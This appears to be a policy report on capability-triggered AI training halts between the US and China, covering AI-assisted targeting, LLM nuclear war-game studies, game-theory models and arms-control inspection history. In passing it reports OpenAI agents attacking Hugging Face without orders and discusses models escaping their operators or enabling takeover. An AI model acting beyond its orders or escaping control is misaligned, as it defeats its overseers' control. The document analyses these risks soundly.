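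The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. On 28 February 2026, two cruise missiles struck one of those targets, an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media give a higher toll.

Early accounts cleared the software. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the rush to blame AI wrong, and its sources pointed to outdated information that people had entered into the system. But in September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI contributed to the strike.

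The two accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the targeting database still listed it as a military site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed the change as early as 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to that database. It also says that nothing reported so far shows AI deciding to attack the school. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, citing Bloomberg, reports that some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its flaws.

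All of this rests on unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame. In October the Pentagon still officially described the investigation as ongoing, while officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

### Drones and faster decisions

On 30 September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Its stated job is to "scale autonomous and robotic capabilities across the joint force", according to *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (Xinhua, 2026), which also mentions a $74 billion request for drones and defences against them.

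The command is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon wants AI to plan its wars. The connection is indirect. A force with tens of thousands of cheap drones has to assign each of them a task, and no human staff can do that by hand. Hegseth's speech is better evidence of expectations for AI. In a passage quoted in The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), he listed "superintelligence" among the things that had already made cheap precision strikes possible, although no superintelligent system exists.

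Chinese military writers have been preoccupied with speed for longer. *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 report by Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese armed forces, described how some of these writers expected machines to fight too fast for human commanders to keep up. China's leadership has since made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI throughout the armed forces, an official goal of its plan to modernise them by 2035. The Belfer Center report mentions researchers at Xi'an Technological University who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations.

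China may also have more to gain from planning models than the United States. Without such models, American commanders can still rely on staff with experience from decades of recent wars, whereas China last fought a major war in 1979. For about ten years, China's military press has complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. A model that did these things even moderately well would be attractive. Outsiders know much more about what Chinese officers hope to do with such models than about what they use.

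### Language models in war games

Researchers have tested models as strategists mostly by putting them in charge of imaginary countries. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had each of five models play eight nations at once, in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyber attack. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

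*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment. Three models played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own move and then chose its actual move, which could differ from the announced one. It had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some scenarios had a deadline and others were open-ended.

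| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of its games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The win counts exclude three games in which a model played a copy of itself. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's move with a more extreme one.

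The forecasting failures are probably the most important result for anyone considering such a model as an adviser. The models often described their opponents well but predicted their actions badly. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's record of empty threats might hide a real strike, but it still forecast that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and it lost to a strategic nuclear attack.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) favors scale over depth. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to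 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. Part of that inconsistency arose because the team ran the models at a setting that adds randomness. Reducing the randomness would make the advice more repeatable but no better.

Language models can also be worse than people at strategy. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) found that human players outperformed them in a Colonel Blotto game, in which each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields and wins those where they have sent more troops.

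These results don't show how a model would perform in a real headquarters. Payne's games had no human players for comparison, and one side's leader had a script that called for taking risks. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) warns that the behaviour of language models in these games reflects their training data and instructions. Developers have also released more capable models since.

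### Why planning makes a poor trigger

A halt triggered by strategic planning would need a way to recognise the capability, which Payne's games suggest would be hard. In those games, a test without deadlines would have rated Claude an outstanding strategist and GPT-5.2 a hopeless one, and a test with deadlines would have reversed the ranking. Governments that disliked the result could reasonably blame the scenario.

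Evaluators also have no correct answers against which to score a model's strategic judgment. Jensen and colleagues set none for their questions because experts disagree about what a state should do in a nuclear crisis. In a hacking test, the model either gets into the network or does not, but a war plan is carried out at most once, and a bad plan can succeed through luck. According to *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), tests of strategic reasoning typically use abstract tasks instead of realistic geopolitical ones.

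Forecasting comes closest to a fair test of strategic planning and intelligence analysis, since events eventually show who was right. Pruet and colleagues say that AI already forecasts world events about as accurately as experts. But good forecasts don't guarantee good plans, and a treaty body would have to wait months to learn whether the forecasts were right.

A better test of strategic skill might help developers build what the treaty was meant to prevent. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the past decade of AI research that deep learning will solve any problem where success can be measured, given enough computing power and data. If that is even roughly right, a reliable measure of strategic skill would also serve as a training target for developers once the treaty's drafters published it.

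Planning is also hard to separate from a model's other abilities. The same reasoning can be used to schedule a retailer's deliveries or a brigade's fuel supply. Pruet and colleagues observe that improvements in mathematics, programming, writing and other tasks have tended to come together. A state could therefore insist, perhaps sincerely, that it had trained a better office assistant. A halt clause broad enough to cover that model would cover nearly every new one, and would amount to a cap on general ability.

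The capability is already in use, so no single event would mark its arrival. Maven was drafting courses of action in March, and the Air Force soon suspended its order to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software. The understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions does not prevent this use, because a human still approves the plan.

### Is analysis what holds commanders back?

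Some doubt that better analysis would win many battles. In early 2024, Ukrainian gunners could often see Russian forces but lacked the shells to hit them. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared an army that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

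Minab supports this view, because somebody had already done the analysis that would have spared the school. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that staff had ignored, for the sake of "expediency", repeated warnings in the Pentagon's own targeting platform to re-check old intelligence. The order for an overwhelming first assault had also shortened the time for checking targets. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) discusses the strike alongside two in Afghanistan, in 2015 and 2021, that together killed at least 52 people. On this reading, faster software mostly lets an army make its usual mistakes more often.

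The tools also make mistakes. According to data published in 2024, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, though the system has changed since. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Officers who know about these errors can correct for them, but they may stop checking after approving several hundred of the system's suggestions without a problem.

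These objections apply more to commanders than to intelligence agencies, which have too few people to read what they collect. Nor have the objections reduced armed forces' demand for the tools. After Minab, Palantir wrote more software to re-check the intelligence behind a target for errors that human reviewers may have missed.

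## Why the temptation to continue is strongest when the trigger fires

Whether a state would honour a halt depends on how much it wants the new capability, what its rival does, and how likely its officials think a catastrophe is. A small model can combine these three factors. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and only their relative sizes matter.

### Two rivals and one choice

Suppose two states have agreed to a halt and a capability has just triggered it. Each now either stops training or continues. If both stop, neither gains or loses, and each scores 0. Five quantities determine the other scores:

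- V is what a state gains if it alone continues and takes the lead.
- L is what the halted state loses by falling behind.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe, such as a loss of control, which hits both states regardless of who caused it.
- p is the probability of that catastrophe if one state continues.
- q is the probability if both continue.

Two hurried programmes are more dangerous than one, so q is larger than p. Rivalry itself adds to the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

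The table gives the score of the state that chooses between the two rows.

| | The rival halts | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | −L − pD |
| Continue | V − pD | −qD |

If both continue, neither gets ahead, so only the danger counts.

If the rival halts, a state gets V − pD by continuing and 0 by halting, so continuing is better if V > pD. If the rival continues, the state gets −qD by continuing and −L − pD by halting, so continuing is better if L > (q − p)D. The second condition includes only the extra danger, q − p, because the rival has already created the danger p, which the state can't escape by halting.

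Now let V and L both be 50 and D be 1,000, and vary only the danger.

| Danger | Continuing alone | Halting alone | Both continue | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2%, q = 3% | 30 | −70 | −30 | Continue, whatever the rival does |
| p = 8%, q = 12% | −30 | −130 | −120 | Do what the rival does |
| p = 8%, q = 15% | −30 | −130 | −150 | Halt, whatever the rival does |

At 2% and 3% the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Both continue and score −30, though both would score 0 if they stopped. Trust doesn't help, because even a state certain that its rival would stop could gain 30 by continuing.

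At 8% and 12% the two states are in an *assurance game*, in which each side prefers to stop if it thinks the other is likely enough to stop too. If a state thinks its rival will halt with probability r, halting scores −130(1 − r) on average and continuing scores −30r − 120(1 − r). Halting is better whenever r is above 25%, so even a suspicious government might stop.

At 8% and 15%, a state does best by halting even while its rival races ahead, because joining the race would add more expected harm than falling behind would.

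In the fourth combination of the two conditions, for example with p at 2% and q at 8%, a state wants to continue if its rival halts and to halt if its rival continues. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Each side tries to convince the other that it will never stop, and both may end up continuing by mistake.

Under the first condition, continuing alone is worthwhile if V/D is greater than p. Here V is 5% of D, so officials who put the risk at 2% would continue and those who put it at 8% would not, even if they agreed completely about the military value.

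In published models, whether states face a prisoner's dilemma tends to depend on the assumptions about catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sets a state's security equal to its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone must lose, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. The formula has no term for a catastrophe that hits both sides, so no level of danger could change this result. Root (2026) added risks such as misuse and loss of control to his game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and found that they could create conditions for cooperation.

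In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model when two states would stop trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Theirs is the published model closest to the one above. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. When the states are evenly matched and bitter rivals, their formulas imply that both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, they face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. If the states are less sure that anyone can build such a system, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

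They also find that a state with a clear lead pauses more readily than its follower. That probably would not carry over to a real halt. In their model, pausing means taking maximum care, and a state that pauses can still win, so a leader gives up little by pausing. A halt would make it give up the next AI model entirely.

### The gain grows as the trigger approaches

States would sign a halt agreement before any system had the trigger capability, when officials could only guess at its value. Suppose that at signing they put V and L at 15, p at 2% and q at 3%. Continuing alone would then score 15 − 20 = −5, so each state would prefer to stop if the other did, and both would sign in good faith. If V and L have risen to 50 by the time a model passes the test, and nothing else has changed, continuing alone scores 50 − 20 = 30. Each state would then prefer to continue even if the other stopped.

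The gain from continuing would rise when the trigger fires, partly because a test that shows a capability is dangerous also shows that it works. A defence ministry that had read only forecasts of AI hacking would now know that a model had broken into a hardened network in all 12 attempts, as one did in the British test. By then, armed forces may also be using earlier versions, with their own staff and budgets. The test also shows which side reached the capability first, so the leader no longer has to worry about falling behind in a race.

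Officials learn much less about p from the test. A successful break-in is direct evidence of military value, but people can still dispute whether a later model would escape its operators. In some cases, danger can rise faster than value. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders, officials had reason to raise their estimates of both, but p probably ought to rise more because a model that ignores its instructions is a poor weapon. The temptation to continue is therefore strongest when the trigger fires only if officials' estimate of the gain has grown faster than their estimate of the danger.

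An early trigger fires before the gain from continuing is largest, but also when the evidence is weaker. Sceptical officials might put p at 1% and q at 1.5%, and then even a gain of 15 would be enough to make them continue.

| When the trigger fires | V and L | p | q | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, and officials believe the warnings | 15 | 2% | 3% | Assurance game |
| Early, and officials doubt them | 15 | 1% | 1.5% | Prisoner's dilemma |
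| Late, and estimates of danger have not moved | 50 | 2% | 3% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Late, and the danger has become evident | 50 | 8% | 12% | Assurance game |

An early halt also does more harm if the warning turns out to be wrong. The states would give up medical and economic benefits to avoid a danger nobody had seen, and governments would be slower to believe the next warning.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is already rising. They cite opinion polls, a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the first AI safety summit that year. Most of this evidence shows concern among researchers and the public, which defence ministries may not share. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven authors work at the Future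 of Life Institute, which published the letter and campaigns against building superintelligence.

### How long a cheater needs

A state that continues training alone may not keep its gain, because its rival may find out and resume training. The model has so far ignored this possibility. Cheating then benefits the state only if it needs less time to turn the capability into usable power than the rival needs to discover the violation (the *detection time*) and respond.

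Let m be the chance that the rival discovers the violation and resumes in time. If it does, both sides race and each scores −qD, so cheating is worth (1 − m)(V − pD) − m × qD on average. With V at 50, p at 2% and q at 3%, this is 30(1 − m) − 30m, which is negative once m is above 50%. With V at 100, the threshold rises to about 73%. Inspections that were good enough to deter cheating when the states signed might therefore not be good enough when the trigger fires.

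The time available to respond may also shrink during the halt itself, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* by Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University. In his example, a follower six months behind the leader would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped and the follower didn't. The follower gets about 80% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. But both states keep adding chips during the halt, with computing power doubling every six months, so a secret programme would run faster the later it started. It would need only 8.6 months to catch up if it started after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two years.

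Discovering cheating ten months after it began would therefore be soon enough if the cheating started when the halt did, but too late if it started a year in. Under his other assumptions, including how much each state will pay for monitoring, both states would keep the agreement for about 19 months. Doubling the cost of monitoring would rule out the agreement from the start.

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a violation in time is enough, at the start, to make compliance the better choice. But a state that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time, and a defence ministry responsible for national survival would be unlikely to accept those odds. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

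He also finds that extreme danger can weaken an agreement. In a version where an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume development after a rival's violation. Its threat to resume is therefore not credible, as in a game of chicken against a rival that has already refused to stop. The threat works only after about six months of safety research, when a race has become survivable enough.

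The time a cheater needs also depends on the capability. A hacking model can be used as soon as training ends, whereas armed forces might need months or years to build their plans around a better planning model. A capability trigger probably helps the cheater, since it fires when the leader already has a capable model and the staff and chips to train another. If a cap were set well below that level, a cheater would have much more development left to do.

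### The American lead

For the United States and China, these times depend on the gap between the two countries, and published estimates of that gap are rough. Mahmood gives six to twelve months, attributed only to "some estimates", and ChinaTalk gives six to seven. Gan borrows the AI Futures Project's scenario, which has a lead of four to eight months, for an unnamed leader and follower.

After an American stop, China could take longer to catch up than its current lag, because a follower has less to copy once the leader stops. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is around six months behind, but Gan calculates a catch-up time of 12 months. ChinaTalk's point that Chinese laboratories rely heavily on American methods supports the longer figure. Catch-up time also depends on computing power. Mahmood reports that China makes only about 4% as much AI computing power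 as the United States, and that most of what it uses comes from smuggled or remotely accessed American chips. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, Gan's catch-up time would fall to 4.4 months.

These estimates compare laboratories, so they don't measure the gap between the two armed forces. Classified programmes may be ahead of or behind what companies release.

The model above assumes evenly matched rivals. Suppose instead that one is ahead, so that when both continue, the leader still gains G and the follower loses G. The leader then scores G − qD in a race. If G is larger than qD, which was 30 in the prisoner's dilemma, the leader prefers an open race to a joint halt and would not stop even if inspection were perfect.

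Mahmood describes a strategy of widening the lead before negotiating, but a bigger lead would make the United States less willing to give it up.

An older model suggests a different benefit of a large lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus the effort it spends on safety, and the highest score wins. If the teams can see each other's capabilities and are bitter enemies, the winner spends only as much effort on safety as its lead allows. On a scale where 1 is complete safety, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance.

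In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster can become more likely when teams know more about their rivals. With two hostile teams, and a range of capability as wide as the range of safety, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows how capable anyone is, and 67% if both do. A public test result would give rivals that knowledge. But the teams in the model cannot agree to stop, and states could hardly verify a halt without knowing what the other side had. The result therefore gives more reason to worry about a halt that fails after a trigger fires than to oppose testing.

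### Would a lead be decisive?

V and L are largest if AI could give one state a *decisive lead*, an advantage so large and lasting that its rival can't catch up or retaliate effectively. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give such an advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. He concluded that the United States had to develop superintelligence first.

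In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept his premise but draw the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Losing control of a system that can defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it. A lead could be decisive only if progress were very fast, which would leave the least time to work out how to control the system. Finally, whoever ran the system could seize power at home. So V can't be enormous unless p and D are also large.

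They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think verification needn't be perfect.

The conclusion depends on valuing racing alone at 2 and mutual restraint at 10, and a government that expected to win safely would not accept that ranking. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe how a rational state might race despite a 10% risk of losing control. It would do so if it saw a 20% chance that China would otherwise build the system and considered Chinese domination at least as bad as losing control. They also limit their optimism to superintelligence. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely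 to succeed because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. Hacking tools have this problem too, and they are useful to a spy agency whether or not anyone dominates the world.

The danger of racing isn't enough on its own to change what states do. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with scores of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the mutual race to 1 to reflect its dangers. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a state scores higher by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Their case for restraint therefore also depends on the gain from racing alone being smaller than it looks.

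Their reasons to think so are fairly strong. A state may need to be many steps ahead before it can dominate anyone. Military strength may still depend on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to build. A capable state could also probably steal a leading model, because AI companies generally reach only the second or third level on a common five-level scale of security, where the top level can withstand the most determined state attackers. They concede that AI which improves AI might still produce a large lead, and the recent speed-up at Anthropic makes that concession more important.

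A rival could also use sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. States can already threaten a rival's most dangerous AI projects, for example with cyber attacks, and Hendrycks and his coauthors think this threat could discourage such projects much as the threat of nuclear retaliation discourages nuclear war. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

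In the two-state model, sabotage lowers the value of continuing alone. If continuing is worth 30 and the rival can wreck the project half the time, the threat deters a state only if it would lose more than 30 when its project is wrecked.

Such a threat requires the rival to know when to act. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025), a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that it would. She argues that states may not be able to say what a future superintelligence would look like, or to find reliable signs that a rival is close to building one. A state that develops a capability may also fail to get its armed forces to use it well. She cites the analyst Edward Geist, who thinks AI may help armies hide and deceive, in which case nuclear forces would remain hard to find and a lead would be worth less.

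A capability trigger partly resolves Lonergan's first doubt, because both sides would agree on a test in advance. But if no single test marks when an advantage becomes decisive, any line they choose will be partly arbitrary. Lonergan thinks states would find it easier to deter particular uses of AI than its development.

If she is right that a lead is hard to turn into power, a halt should be easier to keep. Gan calculates how long an agreement between equals would last, depending on how much secret progress would be decisive. If six months of progress were enough, the agreement could not start. If it took 12 months, the agreement could last about a year, and if it took 18, nearly two. In his main example, a follower that cheats for a whole three-year halt overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the strongest AI first once it resumes development. The cheater gains only if it can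 use its temporary lead before then.

Governments' beliefs about whether a lead in AI would be decisive matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. A state that expects a rival's lead to be decisive will act on that expectation even if it is wrong, as governments that built bomber fleets did before 1939.

### A dropped pledge and a presidential remark

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pausing development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

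The old promise applied whatever rivals did. Judged only by the company's own position, that makes sense if the added danger from racing alongside rivals would outweigh the disadvantage of falling behind. The new version ties restraint to the size of the company's lead, as in the 2013 model, where the leading team has room to be careful only when nobody is close behind. Anthropic still delayed the release of its Mythos model in the year it changed the promise, but it was free to decide how long to wait.

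A company fears losing customers and investors more than losing a war, so its reasons differ from a state's. No competitor had promised to stop alongside it, either. The episode is therefore good evidence that unilateral promises are fragile, but weak evidence about promises between rivals.

On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reports. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Taken literally, the remark means that the loser gets nothing, which makes V and L as large as they can be. It also leaves out the catastrophe that both sides would suffer.

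Trump also announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both wanted moderate safety regulation, and that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A government that thinks it is winning might well accept rules that don't affect its lead but refuse any that would stop that lead from growing.

One line from a press conference is weak evidence of policy, and he may have meant it for voters or investors. We can infer little from it about how he would respond if a model escaped its operators, because an escape would change his estimate of the danger but not of the potential gains.

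## How inspection exposes military secrets

Neither side can rely on a halt that it can't check, but inspectors learn more than whether their host is complying. A visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also show them how to attack the base. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency-security trade-off and argues that it is the main obstacle to limiting weapons.

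### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

In their model, one state might arm secretly while another monitors it. The monitored state keeps to a deal if

[a + d(1 − a)] × S ≥ aW − k

Here a is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds before the monitor reacts, and d is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. W is how much better off the cheater would be once armed than after being caught, and k is the cost of trying. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. It is the most that the monitor can offer for compliance, and the cheater loses it if its cheating comes to light. (The published formula also discounts future gains.)

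This example uses invented values of 20 for S, 100 for W and 4 for k. Battleships take years to build, so the example assumes that a secret attempt to build them has a 10% chance of succeeding. The state then complies if the monitor would detect at least 22% of attempts. For a hacking tool with a 20% chance of success, the monitor would have to detect at least 75%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

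The states' need for security limits how much inspection they can accept. Suppose a monitor able to catch more than 60% of attempts to cheat would learn so much that it would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the deal. The two states could still limit battleships, with a detection rate between 22% and 60%, but no level of inspection would let them limit the hacking tool.

Greater military value raises W, so a deal needs more inspection. But Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible, however valuable the weapon, if inspectors could learn only whether their host was complying. This conflicts with Scharre and Lamberth's view that military value largely decides which limits hold. Coe and Vaynman's result depends on one side being able to compensate the other for its restraint. It is hard to think what China could offer an American government that believed it was about to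 win the AI race, so even perfect inspection would probably not be enough.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

Iraq is the starkest of the historical cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the office also protected him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Saddam was hiding weapons. A deal might have failed anyway, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

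The naval treaties between the world wars needed no inspectors, since rivals could watch the shipyards. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. Britain refused inspections because it feared they would reveal how few war stocks it had, and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to protect it.

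While negotiating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower access. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

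Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The figure covers the races in which the trade-off arose, but the trade-off may not have caused all of them.

### The 1963 test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for years over a ban on all nuclear tests. Each could detect most atmospheric explosions from a distance, but an underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) explains that the early American figure of 20 visits a year was based on inspecting a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory.

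| Date | Visits a year the United States wanted | Visits a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | None |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Spring 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| After the treaty, August 1963 | 7 | None |

When the Soviet Union withdrew its offer in 1961, it said the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The suspicion had some basis. Burr and Montford write that American officials saw inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society, and President Eisenhower spoke of letting in "qualified observers". Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

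Kennedy was willing to accept as few as six visits, or even five, but the two sides never agreed on a number. In July 1963 his envoy, Averell Harriman, assured Khrushchev that the United States had no intention of spying, and then agreed to discuss a ban that needed no inspection, as the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* records. The negotiators finished the treaty in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but underground testing remained legal and became routine. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but the arms race continued.

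The outcome fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well, since the superpowers banned only what they could monitor from outside. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the quarrel over the number of inspections, because a state willing to admit inspectors three times a year had already accepted some risk of spying. Secrecy was also not the only obstacle. In April 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States needed vigorous testing to stay ahead, an objection that would apply to any ban, however well inspected.

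Better instruments later reduced the need for visits. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), in a secret history of its work, records its 1965 estimate that three inspections a year would detect as much as seven would have in 1963. By then the Soviet Union was no longer offering three. The Joint Chiefs also doubted that a few inspections would help, since nobody would know to request a visit after a test that instruments had missed. This objection applies even more strongly to AI, because a secret training run produces no seismic signal.

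In 1965 the agency also proposed banning underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.5, with no inspections. It expected seismic monitoring to leave about nine tremors a year above that size unidentified. A cap on computing power follows the same logic, although the size of a training run is much easier to hide than a large explosion.

### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines 24 military technologies to see why inspection is harder for some than for others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, they will see many other secrets in the process.

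| | Narrow uses | Used very widely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with several kinds of checking | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted visits |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

The bottom right-hand corner, which they call the dead zone, also contains motor vehicles and modern biotechnology. The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Talks on anti-satellite weapons show how negotiations fail there. In 1978 the Soviet Union wanted a ban to include the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The United States refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was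 harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

Hacking tools are therefore already in the dead zone. AI as a whole is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe predict that it will end up in the dead zone too, because only the inner workings of a military system would distinguish it from a civilian one, and because AI is spreading through both armies and economies. This is plausible but goes beyond their evidence. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, partly because states gain little by restraining them, and much of AI's military value comes from improving other weapons.

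They also predict what will happen to controls on military AI. A halt on all training above a stated level would not require inspectors to tell military from civilian models, since it would forbid both. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. That ban would have been easier to monitor but might have cost their economies too much. A general AI halt would have the same advantage and the same cost. Inspections could still expose secrets, because a data centre that trains large models may also hold company secrets and do work for intelligence agencies.

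Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities in the dead zone. They concede that a state could then respond only after the damage was done, which would defeat the purpose of a capability trigger.

### Testing a classified model

Suppose the United States and China agreed to halt once either had a model that could break into a well-defended network, and Chinese evaluators came to test a model that the National Security Agency used. To judge its skill, they would have to watch it work. They might see it exploit a software flaw that the agency had kept secret, and the flaw would lose its value as soon as they warned Beijing. If the model did unusually well against one make of power-station controller, they could guess which targets it had trained on. It might also find flaws in software that American agencies run. If it failed at some attacks, China could assume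 they were beyond it. Chinese officials would have the same worries about American evaluators.

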